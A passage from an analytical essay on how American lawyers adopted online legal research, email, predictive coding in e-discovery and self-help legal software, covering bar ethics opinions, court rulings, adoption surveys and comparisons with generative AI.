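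Price remained a barrier. In 1976 a first Lexis terminal cost $2,550 to install and at least $500 a month. Research time cost $77 to $112 an hour during busy periods, plus $195 an hour while the computer was searching. Because Lexis charged for research by time, a private firm could pass the charges on to the client whose matter required it. The ABA's ethics committee accepted this practice in 1993 but said firms should charge only what the service cost them unless the client had agreed otherwise. The Ohio attorney general's office had no paying clients. When its first bill under hourly pricing exceeded $5,000, it made training compulsory, tracked each person's use, and restricted access once the monthly budget ran out.

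### From an option to an expectation

The history contains little sign that conduct rules delayed online research. According to Stewart, the five questions lawyers most often asked about it concerned accuracy, training, value for money, price and practical arrangements, not professional ethics.

The clearest legal obstacle was that most courts required lawyers to cite the page numbers in West's printed volumes. When Lexis announced in 1985 that it would show those page numbers throughout each decision, West sued for copyright infringement. A federal appeals court sided with West, and Lexis then paid for a licence. In 1998, another appeals court held that copyright did not protect the page numbers. This routine formatting rule had thus helped an established publisher against a newer competitor, even though no court had objected to computer searching.

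Courts came to expect electronic research, mostly as part of lawyers' general duty of competence. In *Smith v. Lewis* (1975), a malpractice case, California's Supreme Court said that lawyers must discover rules that "standard research techniques" would readily reveal. The court did not require a computer, but its standard becomes more demanding as ordinary practice changes. In *Hagopian v. Justice Administrative Commission* (2009), a Florida appeals court remarked that lawyers were now expected to use computer-assisted research. The case concerned the burdens on a court-appointed lawyer, so the remark did not establish that research in books was negligent. In 2012 the ABA added a comment to its competence rule that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology.

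All but the first of these statements came when online research was already common. The duty of competence may have pushed the last holdouts to adopt online research, but it cannot explain the growth in the 1970s and 1980s. The duty could affect AI use similarly, discouraging careless use at first and later making it risky not to use a tool that most competent lawyers rely on.

### What changed in the work

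OBAR's designers wanted lawyers to do their own searching. At first they hoped to save lawyers the time spent fetching books, but according to *The Computer in the Law Firm*, a conference paper on the project, they later cared more about removing intermediaries between lawyers and the cases. The Justice Department and Mead recommended that lawyers who knew the subject do the searching, because the first results often suggested a better search. But this goal was difficult to achieve. Firms used students, and some federal courts employed research specialists to take telephone requests from judges in other cities. Of the 27 users of the Justice Department's system interviewed by Coopers & Lybrand, only six were paralegals or law clerks.

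Computer searches also let lawyers research some questions that had been impractical before, such as how a particular judge had ruled on an issue or whether a company had faced a certain kind of lawsuit. In a survey about the Air Force's search service, published in 1972, two-thirds of respondents said their research would have been practically impossible by ordinary means. However, they had chosen to use the service and probably took their hardest problems to it.

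Finding cases was still only part of legal research. Stewart cites a sceptical Canadian study that divided what lawyers look for into cases with nearly the same facts, cases with analogous facts, and rules they can apply, by reasoning, to a client's situation. Computers were good at finding the first kind and much less useful for the other two. Voedisch reports that speakers and lawyers at a national conference in 1972 had reached a similar conclusion. The systems could search, but lawyers still had to decide which results mattered and how to use them.

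Printed books survived for a long time alongside the databases. When a colleague worried in 1974 that Westlaw would hasten the end of West's books, the company's president replied that West should be the one to end them. But in 1996, when Westlaw was thriving, West still shipped more books than in any previous year. Printed case reports eventually fell out of everyday use.

Online research did not achieve the Ohio lawyers' original aims. MIT SHASS reports that databases made case law more widely available but did little to close the gap between large and small firms. Lawyers also say they spend more time on research now than before automation. Such reports are a rough guide, and databases may not be the cause, since the amount of law has grown enormously. But if lawyers respond to faster searches by searching more, a tool can save 90 minutes per use without reducing their total research hours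 or their clients' bills.

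## Email and the question of client confidentiality

Email raised more questions under professional rules than word processors and research databases had, because a lawyer who sent a client's secrets over the internet might expose them to strangers. Several state bars advised caution in 1995 and 1996, and the ABA did not approve unencrypted email until 1999. By then most large firms were already emailing clients. The rules may have affected what lawyers put in their messages, but they had little visible effect on how many lawyers used email.

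### From 3% to nearly everyone

According to ABA surveys reported by LawNext, 3% of small-firm lawyers used email in 1990, and 23% of solo and small-firm lawyers used it in 1995. If the two groups are similar enough to compare, the log-odds rose from −3.48 to −1.21, a growth rate k of about 0.45 a year. On a logistic curve with that growth rate, email use among these lawyers would take almost ten years to rise from 10% to 90%, reaching 50% in about 1997 and 90% in about 2002.

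A Los Angeles County Bar Association survey in late 1996 found a much higher figure, with nearly 70% of respondents having used the internet in the previous three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nerds Cast a Wider Net*. The curve puts email use at only about a third by then, so the extra year explains little of the gap. The question was much looser, since a single website visit in three months counted, and many respondents went online for research, news or shopping. The sample also came from one large city and was not limited to small firms. Lawyers who liked computers may have been more willing to answer, too. *The High-Tech Legal Practice* (Leonard, 1998) cites a national estimate from 1996 that a quarter to a third of lawyers in private practice used the internet in their work, which is much closer to the curve.

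Adoption appears much faster when measured by firm. Shiels reports that among the 500 largest firms, the share offering lawyers the internet for research was 5% in 1992, 14% in 1993, 58% in 1994 and 77% in 1995. These figures give a k of about 1.4, three times the rate for small-firm lawyers. At that rate, adoption rises from 10% to 90% in just over three years. But a firm with only one connection, in its library, could presumably report that it offered access.

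In a 1997 ABA survey, more than 90% of the large firms that responded used the internet to communicate with clients, according to Elizabeth Davidson of *The Lawyer*, a British magazine. MacCallum's *American survey reveals 99% firms access Internet* describes a later ABA survey that also covered solo lawyers, small firms and corporate legal departments. That survey probably dates from 1999, since 71% of large firms in it had a website, compared with about half in 1997. Almost all respondents could go online at work, but they did so more often for research than to write to clients or colleagues.

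### Clients who insisted

Email, unlike a word processor, is useful to a lawyer only if other people have it too. Each new user makes it more valuable to the others, which economists call a network effect. Ten users can form 45 pairs of correspondents, while twenty can form 190.

Leonard cites an estimate that 2% of Americans used email in 1992 and 15% in 1997, so a lawyer with typical clients could have reached few of them by email in those years. A lawyer with corporate clients could have reached many more, because most in-house lawyers were online by 1996. This may be one reason large firms adopted email before small ones. In 1995 Lexis Counsel Connect, an online service for lawyers, and Martindale-Hubbell, which publishes a directory of lawyers, announced a plan to give every lawyer an email address. This would have given lawyers more people to email, as long as the recipients checked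 their messages.

Once clients had email, they could press their lawyers to get it. Richardson (1998), in *How a Sole Practitioner Uses the "Electronic Office"*, reports that some corporate legal departments required outside lawyers to have it. The departments wanted quick answers to simple questions and drafts they could edit on their own computers. Bill Gates said in 1997 that Microsoft insisted that all its lawyers have email: "We won't deal with them unless we have that kind of access." *ABA Issues Updated E-mail Guidance* (Colorado Legal Ethics, 2017), which quotes Gates, argues that lawyers accepted email only because clients demanded it.

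The chemical company DuPont went further. In 1996 it set up an internet system for sharing documents with its outside lawyers, according to FindLaw's *Law and DisOrder*, a reprinted magazine article from 1999. DuPont had been using more than 300 law firms and kept only 34, all of which had shown they used technology well. Its main aim was to cut its legal costs, however, so many of the other firms might have lost its business anyway. The article also says such dramatic cases were rare. And all these examples involve companies that bought a great deal of legal work, which gave them much more influence over how their lawyers communicated than someone who needed a divorce had.

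Generative AI has no comparable network effect, since a lawyer can use a chatbot even if no client or opponent does. Clients may still insist that their lawyers use AI, but to save money or time, not because they need a shared way to communicate.

### Is email private enough?

Rule 1.6 of the ABA's model code, which most states follow in some form, forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without the client's consent. The question was whether sending an email might count as revealing it. An internet message travels in pieces through computers that belong to many organizations, each of which stores the pieces briefly and passes them on. Leonard warned that the people who ran these computers could read the messages, and that hackers had "sniffer" programs that could pick out mail to or from a particular person. Intercepting email was a federal crime, but the law let service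 providers look at messages when running their systems required it. Leonard concluded that lawyers should encrypt confidential messages so that only the recipient could read them.

State bars deal with questions about client confidentiality through ethics committees, whose opinions are mostly advisory. The South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 94-27*, issued in January 1995, answered a lawyer with a physical disability who wanted to advise clients entirely online. The committee found no earlier authority, so it relied on opinions about cellular phones, whose calls outsiders could overhear. It concluded that communicating with clients online might break Rule 1.6 unless the lawyer could be certain of confidentiality or the client expressly waived it. In July 1995, the North Carolina State Bar also treated email much like cellular phones, but asked only for reasonable care and a warning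 to the client.

Iowa was the strictest state on email. In 1996 lawyers asked its ethics board to stop requiring encryption for sensitive material, arguing that the internet was no riskier than a telephone or Federal Express. The board replied that it had to consider how risky email was, not whether other methods were equally risky. For sensitive material, it required lawyers to get the client's written consent or use encryption or similar protection.

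The board was right that a familiar risk can still be too high. But Hricik and Falkingham point out in *Lawyers Still Worry Too Much About Transmitting E-Mail Over the Internet* (2005) that the board did not apply the same test to the telephone. Phone companies could also monitor calls, and Federal Express reserved the right to open packages, yet nobody asked clients for written consent to use either. Hricik had a stake in the question, since the ABA and several states had relied on his earlier articles defending email.

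Most committees came to accept the comparison between email and the telephone. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Opinion No. 96-10*, issued in May 1997, was an influential early example. In 1990 the association had told lawyers not to discuss confidential matters on cordless or mobile phones, whose signals travelled over the open air. It treated email differently because messages travelled over telephone lines, where intercepting them required an illegal wiretap. Lawyers did not need a client's consent to use email, and they needed encryption only for matters so sensitive that an ordinary telephone would also be unsafe.

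The ABA's ethics committee reached much the same conclusion in Formal Opinion 99-413, issued in March 1999. The Energy Bar Association's *Report of the Committee on Ethics* (2000) sets out the ABA committee's reasoning. The ABA committee interpreted Rule 1.6 as requiring a reasonable expectation of privacy, not a guarantee. It then considered the ways lawyers already communicated. Thieves can steal letters, eavesdroppers can tap telephones, and a fax can reach the wrong desk, but everyone agreed that lawyers could use all three.

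The committee then compared four kinds of email with these methods. A message sent directly from one computer to another over a phone line resembled a fax and was harder to tap than a call. A message inside a firm's private network could go astray, but no more easily than a fax. Messages sent through an online service such as America Online, or across the internet, carried the extra risk that hackers or the provider's staff would read them. But intercepting them took more skill than tapping a phone, especially when a message's packets followed different routes. Federal law also made interception a crime and limited the reasons for which a provider could inspect messages. The committee therefore approved all four kinds of email. For highly sensitive information, it told lawyers to consult the client and follow their instructions.

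This argument is strong on interception but weaker on storage. Leonard had noted that email leaves copies on several computers that can survive after the sender and recipient delete the message, whereas a post office does not copy the letters it handles. The ABA's position also depended on the technology of the time. LawSites (2017) reported that the ABA issued a new opinion in May 2017, under which some circumstances call for "particularly strong protective measures" such as encryption.

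### Did the rules cause the delay?

In *Behind stables and saloons*, Britton treats the ABA's late approval of email as evidence that lawyers are slow to adopt technology. He writes that email went on sale in 1983 but that the ABA did not formally approve it until 1999. That sixteen-year gap measures how long the ABA took to issue an opinion, not how long lawyers took to start using email.

The cautious opinions came too late to explain the slow start. Colorado's bar issued one in 1992, asking lawyers to take reasonable care with any new means of communication, but South Carolina, North Carolina and Iowa did not issue theirs until 1995 and 1996. By 1995 almost a quarter of solo and small-firm lawyers were using email. Email then kept spreading quickly while the official advice was unsettled, and almost all large firms were writing to clients online two years before the ABA's opinion.

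Some committees acknowledged that they were responding to what lawyers already did. In the South Carolina Bar's *Ethics Advisory Opinion 97-08*, issued in June 1997, the committee reversed its position of two and a half years earlier and noted that email "has become commonplace". It also cited better technology and changes in the law. But the main statute it relied on, which dated from 1986 and was amended in 1994, was already in force before the earlier opinion, so lawyers' habits had changed more than the law had. In February 1998 the D.C. Bar's *Transmission of Confidential Information by Electronic Mail* likewise explained that a "recent explosion" in email between lawyers and clients had raised the question.

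No state-by-state adoption figures are available, so lawyers in Iowa may have taken up email slightly later than those in Illinois. Nationally, the opinions approved a practice that was already widespread. The date of a formal approval, such as the ABA's 2024 opinion on generative AI, is therefore a poor guide to when lawyers start using a tool.

Worries about confidentiality had a clearer effect on what lawyers used email for. *Survey: Most lawyers avoid sensitive e-mail* (1998) describes a survey of lawyers at the 1,200 largest American firms, commissioned by The Affiliates, a legal staffing company. Of those who answered, 60% emailed clients several times a week and 42% did so daily. Yet 33% were "very unwilling" to put confidential information in an email and another 26% were "somewhat unwilling". FindLaw cites ABA surveys from the same year in which over 75% of small firms and 60% of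 large ones did not send sensitive information electronically.

It is hard to tell how much of this reluctance came from professional rules. The Affiliates' executive director thought lawyers were waiting for clearer legal guidance. But at least six state or local bars had accepted unencrypted email by the time the results appeared, and a careful lawyer might have kept secrets out of email even without a rule. The danger seems to have been small. In 2005 Hricik and Falkingham knew of no reported case in which someone had intercepted a lawyer's email in transit, and major insurers reported no claims to them. By then no bar prohibited unencrypted email.

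A national encryption requirement could have hurt adoption more. According to Colorado Legal Ethics, encryption software was clumsy in the 1990s, and lawyers and clients both hated it. Both sides also needed compatible software, so a lawyer could have emailed confidentially with only the few clients who had installed it. Email would have lost much of its network effect.

### Printed messages and faster replies

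A former ABA Journal reporter, writing on the blog of the litigation software company Nextpoint, remembers learning in 2001 that many lawyers had assistants open their email, print it and bring it to them. The reporter also recalls that many lawyers had no computer in their offices, which is hard to reconcile with the ABA's 2002 survey. Having an assistant handle email resembles dictation. A survey could count a lawyer who worked this way as an email user, even though the client's message had to wait for the assistant.

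British firms also adopted email unevenly. A survey of 602 small and mid-sized firms, published in 2003 and summarized in Ghost Digest's *IT & the Lawyer*, found that 92% of those with internet access emailed people outside the firm, but only 40% used email internally. The difference makes sense in a small office, where colleagues can easily talk in person. Many solicitors still avoided computers, and no more than half emailed banks, estate agents or the Land Registry.

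Clients also began to expect faster answers. Philip Hamilton, who managed a Florida law firm, complained in the 1999 article reprinted by FindLaw that they wanted "an instant response, not a reasoned response". British solicitors from 25 small firms described the same pressure in focus groups, according to the Law Society Gazette's *E-MAIL*. These are complaints from the people under pressure, not measurements of reply times, but they suggest that lawyers did not keep all the time email saved them, because clients who could send a question in seconds were less willing to wait days for advice. Within a few years of the printed messages, Nextpoint's writer recalls, lawyers were among the earliest and keenest users of the BlackBerry, a phone that let them answer email away from the office.

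## E-discovery and the slow acceptance of predictive coding

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. As companies moved their records and conversations onto computers, their lawyers had to learn e-discovery, which means finding, reviewing and handing over electronic documents. Predictive coding, software that learns from lawyers' sample decisions which documents are relevant, was optional. A federal judge approved its use in 2012, when early research was already favourable, but only 12% of lawyers in a 2018 national survey said they used it.

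### Handling electronic documents

In 2006, amendments to the federal courts' rules made electronically stored information a separate category of evidence, which a party could demand as it could paper. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a RAND study of discovery costs, reports that most states also adopted or changed rules to deal with e-discovery. A lawyer who disliked computers could still dictate letters and do research in books, but could not simply ignore a request for a client's emails. In the American Bar Association's 2022 technology survey, about 70% of respondents reported receiving e-discovery requests, at rates from twice a year to more than once a day.

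RAND collected cost figures for 57 lawsuits and investigations from eight very large companies. In a typical case, gathering the documents accounted for 8% of the cost and processing them, for example by removing duplicates, accounted for 19%. The other 73% paid for review, in which lawyers read each document to decide whether the other side had asked for it and whether it was privileged, as a confidential message between the company and its lawyers might be. About 70% of all spending went to outside law firms. RAND warned that its companies and cases were not a representative sample, and the shares could be very different in a small lawsuit.

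Document review was hard to make cheaper. Companies had already hired temporary lawyers and sent work to India and the Philippines. The fastest reviewers were supposed to read 100 documents an hour, or one every 36 seconds. RAND calculated that a trained speed reader could skim about 600 words in that time and understand half of them. Any large saving had to come from reading fewer documents.

### How predictive coding works

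*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* was the first case in which a court approved predictive coding. Five women had sued an advertising group and its American public relations company, MSL, for sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search.

MSL's lawyers began with a random sample of 2,399 emails and marked each one relevant or irrelevant. A sample of that size estimates a percentage to within two points, 19 times out of 20. But if 1% of all the emails were relevant, the sample would include only about 24 relevant ones. The lawyers therefore added emails they chose themselves or found by keyword search, including 4,000 from keywords the women's lawyers suggested. Senior lawyers did all the marking, because the software would learn from their decisions.

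The software compared the relevant and irrelevant examples and gave every email a score from 0 to 100. The plan then called for seven rounds of correction. In each round, the lawyers would check at least 500 more emails and the software would adjust its scores. The lawyers would then choose a cut-off, read the emails above it and set aside the rest. Finally, they would read a random sample of 2,399 emails from those set aside to check whether the software had missed anything important.

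Recall and precision measure how well such a search has worked. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search finds, and precision is the share of the selected documents that are relevant. Suppose a company has 100,000 emails, of which 2,000 are relevant, and the software selects 3,000, of which 1,600 are relevant. Recall is 80% (1,600 out of 2,000) and precision is 53% (1,600 out of 3,000). If the lawyers lower the cut-off to take in 6,000 emails, and read the extra 3,000 to find another 200 relevant ones, recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 30%.

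In a real case, nobody knows that there are 2,000 relevant emails, so the lawyers have to estimate the number by sampling the emails the software rejected. They might read 1,940 of the 97,000, or one in fifty, and find eight relevant ones. That suggests the software missed about 400, which gives a recall of 80%. The estimate is rough, because another sample could easily have contained four relevant emails or fourteen, which would make the estimated recall 89% or 70%.

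The main dispute in *Da Silva Moore* was over the cut-off. MSL wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked emails, which at $5 each would cost $200,000. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck called this a "pig in a poke" and wanted to see the ranking first, since a limit of 40,000 would be unacceptable if it left out many highly relevant emails.

### The evidence that it worked

Most lawyers searched electronic documents by keyword, a method that had performed badly in its classic test. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied a real corporate lawsuit with almost 40,000 documents. Two defence lawyers wrote requests, and experienced paralegals searched until the lawyers were satisfied that they had at least 75% of the relevant material. Across the 40 requests measured, average precision (the share of retrieved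 documents that were relevant) was 79%, but average recall (the share of relevant documents that were retrieved) was only 20%. The lawyers saw mostly relevant documents and could not see the ones they were missing.

The searches missed documents for the same reason that searches of legal research databases had missed cases, which was that users had to guess the words the writer had used. Employees' words are harder to guess than judges' because employees use nicknames, slang and misspellings, while judges write in a fairly formal vocabulary. The test covered a single lawsuit and one IBM program, so 20% is not a reliable figure for keyword searches in general. The lawyers' overconfidence is probably the more lasting result, since a modern keyword search gives no better indication of what it has left out.

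People who read every document also make many mistakes. RAND describes a study in which seven teams of lawyers with similar training and the same instructions reviewed the same 28,000 documents, which had been sorted into 12,000 groups. One team judged 23% of the groups relevant to the request, and another judged 54% relevant.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared human reviewers with software. It drew on a 2009 exercise in which research teams used software to search 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, for documents that answered mock legal requests. Law students and professional reviewers read samples of the same collection without such software. A senior lawyer settled any disagreements that the teams appealed.

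In the five searches that Grossman and Cormack examined, the technology-assisted teams averaged 76.7% recall and 84.7% precision, compared with 59.3% and 31.7% for the human reviewers. The difference in precision was far too large to be chance, but the difference in recall was not statistically significant. The teams read an average of 1.9% of the collection. One of them, from the University of Waterloo, spent about 30 hours on each search, whereas reading everything at 100 documents an hour would have taken more than 8,300 hours.

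Many of the human errors were simple oversights. The authors examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected and considered only 4% debatable. In a search for messages about destroying documents, one reviewer rejected an email whose sender planned to be "shredding" until 11am.

The comparison favoured the software because Grossman and Cormack used only two of the eleven teams, chosen as the likeliest to outperform human reviewers. Cormack had worked on one of the two entries, Waterloo's. The result shows what skilled users could achieve, and an ordinary law firm using a commercial product may do much worse. Waterloo's team also had a person look at every document it submitted, so the study supports having people read far fewer documents, but not removing them from the review.

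Estimates of the savings were less reliable. RAND proposed a target of cutting review costs by 75%, which people sometimes repeat as a finding. RAND called the target "admittedly arbitrary" and chose it because it would bring the cost of review down to about the cost of processing. Its main evidence that predictive coding could reach the target was a 2009 study by Equivio, a company that sold such software. In that study, predictive coding would have saved about 80% of lawyers' hours on a set of documents that people had already reviewed. If review is 73% of the total cost, cutting it by 80% lowers the total by 58%, but Equivio's figure left out the software company's fees.

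The sceptics mostly object to using the software without human review. In *Humans Against the Machines*, Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2020) argue that enthusiasts have exaggerated the findings of the early studies. In their own research, predictive coding was unreliable at picking out the key documents that lawyers use at trial. They also warn that a party relying on software alone might hand privileged messages to its opponent. But they use predictive coding in almost all their cases and say it offers clients significant benefits.

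### A judge's approval

Before 2012 lawyers had a good reason to hold back from predictive coding, because no court had ruled on it. None of RAND's eight companies used it for review, and at the end of 2011 RAND could find no publicized case in which anyone had. RAND thought the lack of a ruling might be the most important obstacle, since few lawyers wanted to be the first to defend the method before a judge. Peck had written in October 2011 that many lawyers seemed to be waiting for a court's approval.

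Peck gave that approval four months later in *Da Silva Moore*, ruling that computer-assisted review was acceptable "in appropriate cases". He did not order anyone to use it, though some blogs reported that he had. Both sides had accepted MSL's use of predictive coding in principle but disagreed about how MSL should carry it out, and the women's lawyers later objected to the whole plan. Other courts soon followed, and by 2015 Peck was calling it "black letter law", meaning settled law, that a party could use predictive coding on its own documents if it wished. Irish and English courts had also approved the method by 2016.

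In *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), Peck ruled on whether one side could make the other use predictive coding. Pauline Hyles, a city employee who was suing for discrimination, wanted the city to search its files that way, but the city preferred keywords. Peck agreed with Hyles that predictive coding was generally cheaper and better, and would have liked the city to use it, but refused to order it. Peck reasoned that the party holding the documents is in the best position to decide how to search them, and that the law requires a reasonable and proportionate search, not the best one possible. If Hyles later showed that the results were deficient, the city might have to search again. Peck added that refusing to use predictive coding might one day be unreasonable, but was not yet.

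Lawyers were therefore allowed but not required to use predictive coding. Most did not adopt it after it was approved, whereas most large firms were already using email when the ABA approved it. Ralph Losey, whose firm won the *Da Silva Moore* ruling, had expected the decision to lead many lawyers to use predictive coding. In the National Law Review's *Explanation of the Legal Profession's Remarkably Slow Adoption of Predictive Coding* (2016), Losey wrote that many judges had approved it instead and were still waiting for lawyers to catch up.

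### How many lawyers use it

The trade blog eDiscovery Today (2020) reported that 12% of lawyers in the ABA's 2018 survey used predictive coding to process or review e-discovery material, and 80% used keyword search. By 2022, use of predictive coding had risen to 19.2%, while use of keyword search was almost unchanged at 80.6%. That year, 73% of respondents said they were completely unfamiliar with predictive coding.

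On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, a rise from 12% to 19.2% in four years means a growth rate k of about 0.14 a year. At that rate, adoption would take more than 30 years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about ten years for email among small-firm lawyers. This estimate is fragile because the 19.2% may refer only to the 54% of 2022 respondents who said they ever processed or reviewed electronic documents. In that case, the share of all respondents was about 10%, and there may have been no growth at all. But 28% reported using "AI-assisted search", and some of them may have been using predictive coding under another name.

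Surveys of e-discovery specialists give much higher figures. In ComplexDiscovery's *The Predictive Coding Technologies and Protocols Spring 2020 Survey* (2020), 97% of respondents used technology-assisted review to identify relevant documents. In its *Predictive Coding Technologies and Protocols Survey* (2021), 38% used predictive coding more than half the time and 80% used it at least 5% of the time. The surveys had 63 and 65 respondents, and half of the 2021 respondents worked for companies that sell software or services. ComplexDiscovery describes both surveys as non-scientific. People who agree to answer questions about predictive coding are also likely to know and use it.

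The latest figures come from a larger survey, which 559 people answered between December 2025 and January 2026. According to eDiscovery Today's *2026 State of the Industry Report Is Out* (2026), 34.4% used predictive coding in all or most of their cases, about twice the share who used generative AI that often. Another 26.9% used predictive coding in very few cases or none. Software and service providers made up 37% of respondents, so this survey also overstates use among lawyers generally.

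The ABA's question measures how widely lawyers use predictive coding, while the specialist surveys mostly measure the share of each respondent's cases that involve it. Even among specialists, that share does not seem to have increased since 2021. The two surveys differ too much in wording and respondents to rule out modest growth, but use of a tool that was becoming universal would probably have grown more in five years.

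Lawyers probably use predictive coding most often in the largest and most urgent matters, such as those involving a "second request", a demand for documents that the government can make when it investigates a merger. In Morgan Lewis' *Legal Tech's Predictions for E-discovery in 2026* (2026), a lawyer at the firm says the Justice Department's Antitrust Division has been at the forefront of predictive coding, approving some parties' plans and occasionally rejecting others. Stephen Embry, a lawyer writing for Above the Law in November 2025, recalls that technology-assisted review "begrudgingly became the norm" because courts set short deadlines. The few predictive coding users in the ABA's 2022 survey also gave a short timeframe as their reason.

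### Why so few lawyers use it

Many lawyers rarely have enough documents to make predictive coding worthwhile. The *Da Silva Moore* plan required lawyers to read more than 12,000 emails to train and check the software. That was 0.4% of MSL's three million emails, but a lawyer with 10,000 emails could read them all with less effort. Newer methods need less preparation, though someone still has to buy the software, learn it and check the results. RAND recommended the technique mainly for collections at least as large as those in its own study. In the ABA's 2022 survey, 42% of respondents worked alone or in firms with fewer than ten lawyers, and fewer than half were mainly litigators. *A Reflection on eDiscovery Today's 2026 State of the Industry Report* (Fong, 2026) quotes Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, as saying that most court cases do not involve the sums at stake in the "big"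 ones.

This probably explains most of the gap between ordinary lawyers and specialists. It also changes the growth estimate, because the ceiling on adoption may be far below 100%. If only a quarter of lawyers would ever have a use for predictive coding, the ABA figures give a k of about 0.32, and the rise from 10% to 90% of that ceiling takes less than 14 years. The quarter is only a guess, but much of the apparent slowness could come from counting lawyers who had no need for the tool. Generative AI probably has a higher ceiling, since a lawyer can use it to draft a letter even in a case with only ten documents.

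Some lawyers still preferred keywords even in cases with millions of documents, probably because they feared a dispute with the other side. A party that searched by keyword usually handed over the relevant documents and kept the rest. But MSL had to show its opponents every non-privileged document it used for training, including the irrelevant ones, and explain its method in court. *A Case Where TAR Wasn't Required May Be the Best Case* (2022), from the e-discovery standards group EDRM, discusses the concern that opponents' demands for involvement discourage parties from using the technology. In *Hyles*, the city refused to use it partly because it doubted that the two sides could agree on the training documents.

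This was a double standard, much like the Iowa ethics board's treatment of email. Keyword search had a worse record, but it was familiar, so opponents asked fewer questions about it. A newer method called continuous active learning should have eased the problem. The software keeps suggesting the documents most likely to be relevant and learns from the reviewer's decision on each one, so there is no separate training set to argue over. By 2021, 85% of the respondents to ComplexDiscovery's survey used it. Peck had recommended the method in 2016, yet most lawyers in the ABA's later survey had not heard of predictive coding.

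Hourly billing gave law firms a motive to resist predictive coding because document review brought them a great deal of money. RAND listed the loss of this revenue among the likely barriers. But lawyers who had never heard of predictive coding could not have been avoiding it to protect their fees, and many of the companies RAND studied were already moving the first round of review from their main law firms to cheaper ones. In *Hyles*, New York City planned to use salaried staff rather than bill by the hour, so a faster review would have saved it little cash, while the software might have cost extra. Billing may have kept some large firms from promoting predictive coding to clients, but there is little direct evidence of how often that happened.

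Losey attributes the slow acceptance of predictive coding mainly to a lack of skill, saying that many lawyers tried it, used it badly, got poor results and went back to keywords without telling anyone. Some of the products were also poor, but Losey considers that a lesser cause. Losey promotes a particular way of using the software, and so has some interest in saying that other lawyers use it wrongly. Still, specialists share the general complaint. When the 2026 survey asked which problem people discuss too little, the most common answer was lack of e-discovery competence, as it had been in the five previous years. It made up 22% of all answers and nearly half of those from government respondents.

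Lack of skill and case size are hard to separate as reasons for the slow acceptance of predictive coding. A lawyer who meets a very large document collection once every few years has little reason to learn the method and little chance to practise it. When such a case arrives, the deadline leaves no time to learn, and keyword searches are the safe choice. Specialist vendors and consultants can supply the missing skill, which may be why predictive coding became common in their work without becoming familiar to the profession.

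### Did discovery become cheaper?

Digital documents are easier to search than paper, which could have made discovery cheaper even without predictive coding, but people also create and keep far more of them. If software cuts the price of reviewing each document by three quarters and the number of documents quadruples, the client pays the same as before.

The evidence on which effect was larger is thin. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reviewed it in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* and concluded that causal claims about digitization are difficult to make. They report that discovery accounts for a third to a half of the cost of lawsuits that use it. Among the 200 largest American companies, average yearly spending on major litigation rose 74%, from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.

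The rise is weak evidence that opponents used the extra documents to drive up each other's costs. The figures cover all litigation spending, not just discovery, and could reflect more lawsuits, larger claims or higher hourly rates. Consumer prices also rose by about a quarter over those years. Because the series ends four years before *Da Silva Moore*, it cannot show whether predictive coding saved money.

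Curl and colleagues also cite an estimate from a trade association of defence lawyers that parties produced more than a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. The association's members represent the companies that pay for discovery, so it had a reason to stress the waste. Most lawsuits also settle before trial, and documents that never reach a courtroom can still influence a settlement.

Digitization also created the cost of preserving electronic documents. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep any emails and files that might be relevant, and a judge can punish it for deleting them. All the companies that RAND interviewed considered preservation a significant expense, and some believed it cost them more than producing documents, but most admitted that they had never tracked it. Predictive coding would not have reduced this cost much, since a company has to preserve its documents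 before anyone reviews them.

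## Self-help legal software and the ban on unlicensed practice

Lawyers used word processors, research databases and predictive coding as tools and remained responsible for the results. People without a lawyer use self-help legal software on their own, so the ban on the unauthorized practice of law (UPL) can apply to the product itself. Enforcement seldom kept such products off the market for long. A federal court banned one program in Texas in 1999, but the legislature legalized it within about five months, and the document service LegalZoom stayed in business through a long series of disputes. The rules had a more lasting effect on what these companies sold, limiting them mostly to documents and leaving advice to licensed lawyers. Chatbots now offer the public something much closer to advice, and one of the first lawsuits over whether that is legal was still pending in October 2026.

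### What the rules forbid

All fifty states prohibit the unlicensed practice of law, but their definitions of it differ. Barton (2023) reports in *The Future of American Legal Tech* that, at a minimum, every state bars non-lawyers from appearing in court for someone else or giving "legal advice". Texas's definition covers any service that requires legal skill or knowledge, according to TexasLawHelp's *Limits on Non-Lawyer Help in Court Cases*. Offenders can face steep fines and, in some states, criminal charges.

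Bans on unlicensed legal practice are newer than the legal profession. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practise law, and Indiana's 1851 constitution gave the right to every voter. Early bans in other states targeted unlicensed people who represented others in court. In the late 1800s corporations began doing legal work outside the courtroom, and in 1917 Illinois banned them from providing legal services to customers. People may still represent themselves, but this exemption does not cover a friend who drafts their court papers.

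Enforcement varies by state. Texas has a committee of six lawyers and three other citizens, appointed by its Supreme Court, according to Quimbee's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. The State Bar challenged LegalZoom in North Carolina, the attorney general did so in Washington, and the company's own customers sued it in Missouri. Barton finds that most complaints come from lawyers who serve individuals and small businesses, and few from the public. Large companies rarely have trouble with enforcement. JP Morgan said that its contract-reading program reviewed about 12,000 contracts a year and replaced 360,000 hours of work by lawyers and loan officers. No regulator objected, probably because nobody involved had a reason to complain.

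The hardest question is where legal information ends and legal advice begins. A book that explains wills gives information, and a lawyer who tells a widow which will to sign gives advice. A program that adds a clause naming a guardian when the user reports having young children is difficult to classify. It fits the will to one person's circumstances, as a lawyer would, but a printed form could achieve the same result with the instruction "If you have young children, complete part 4."

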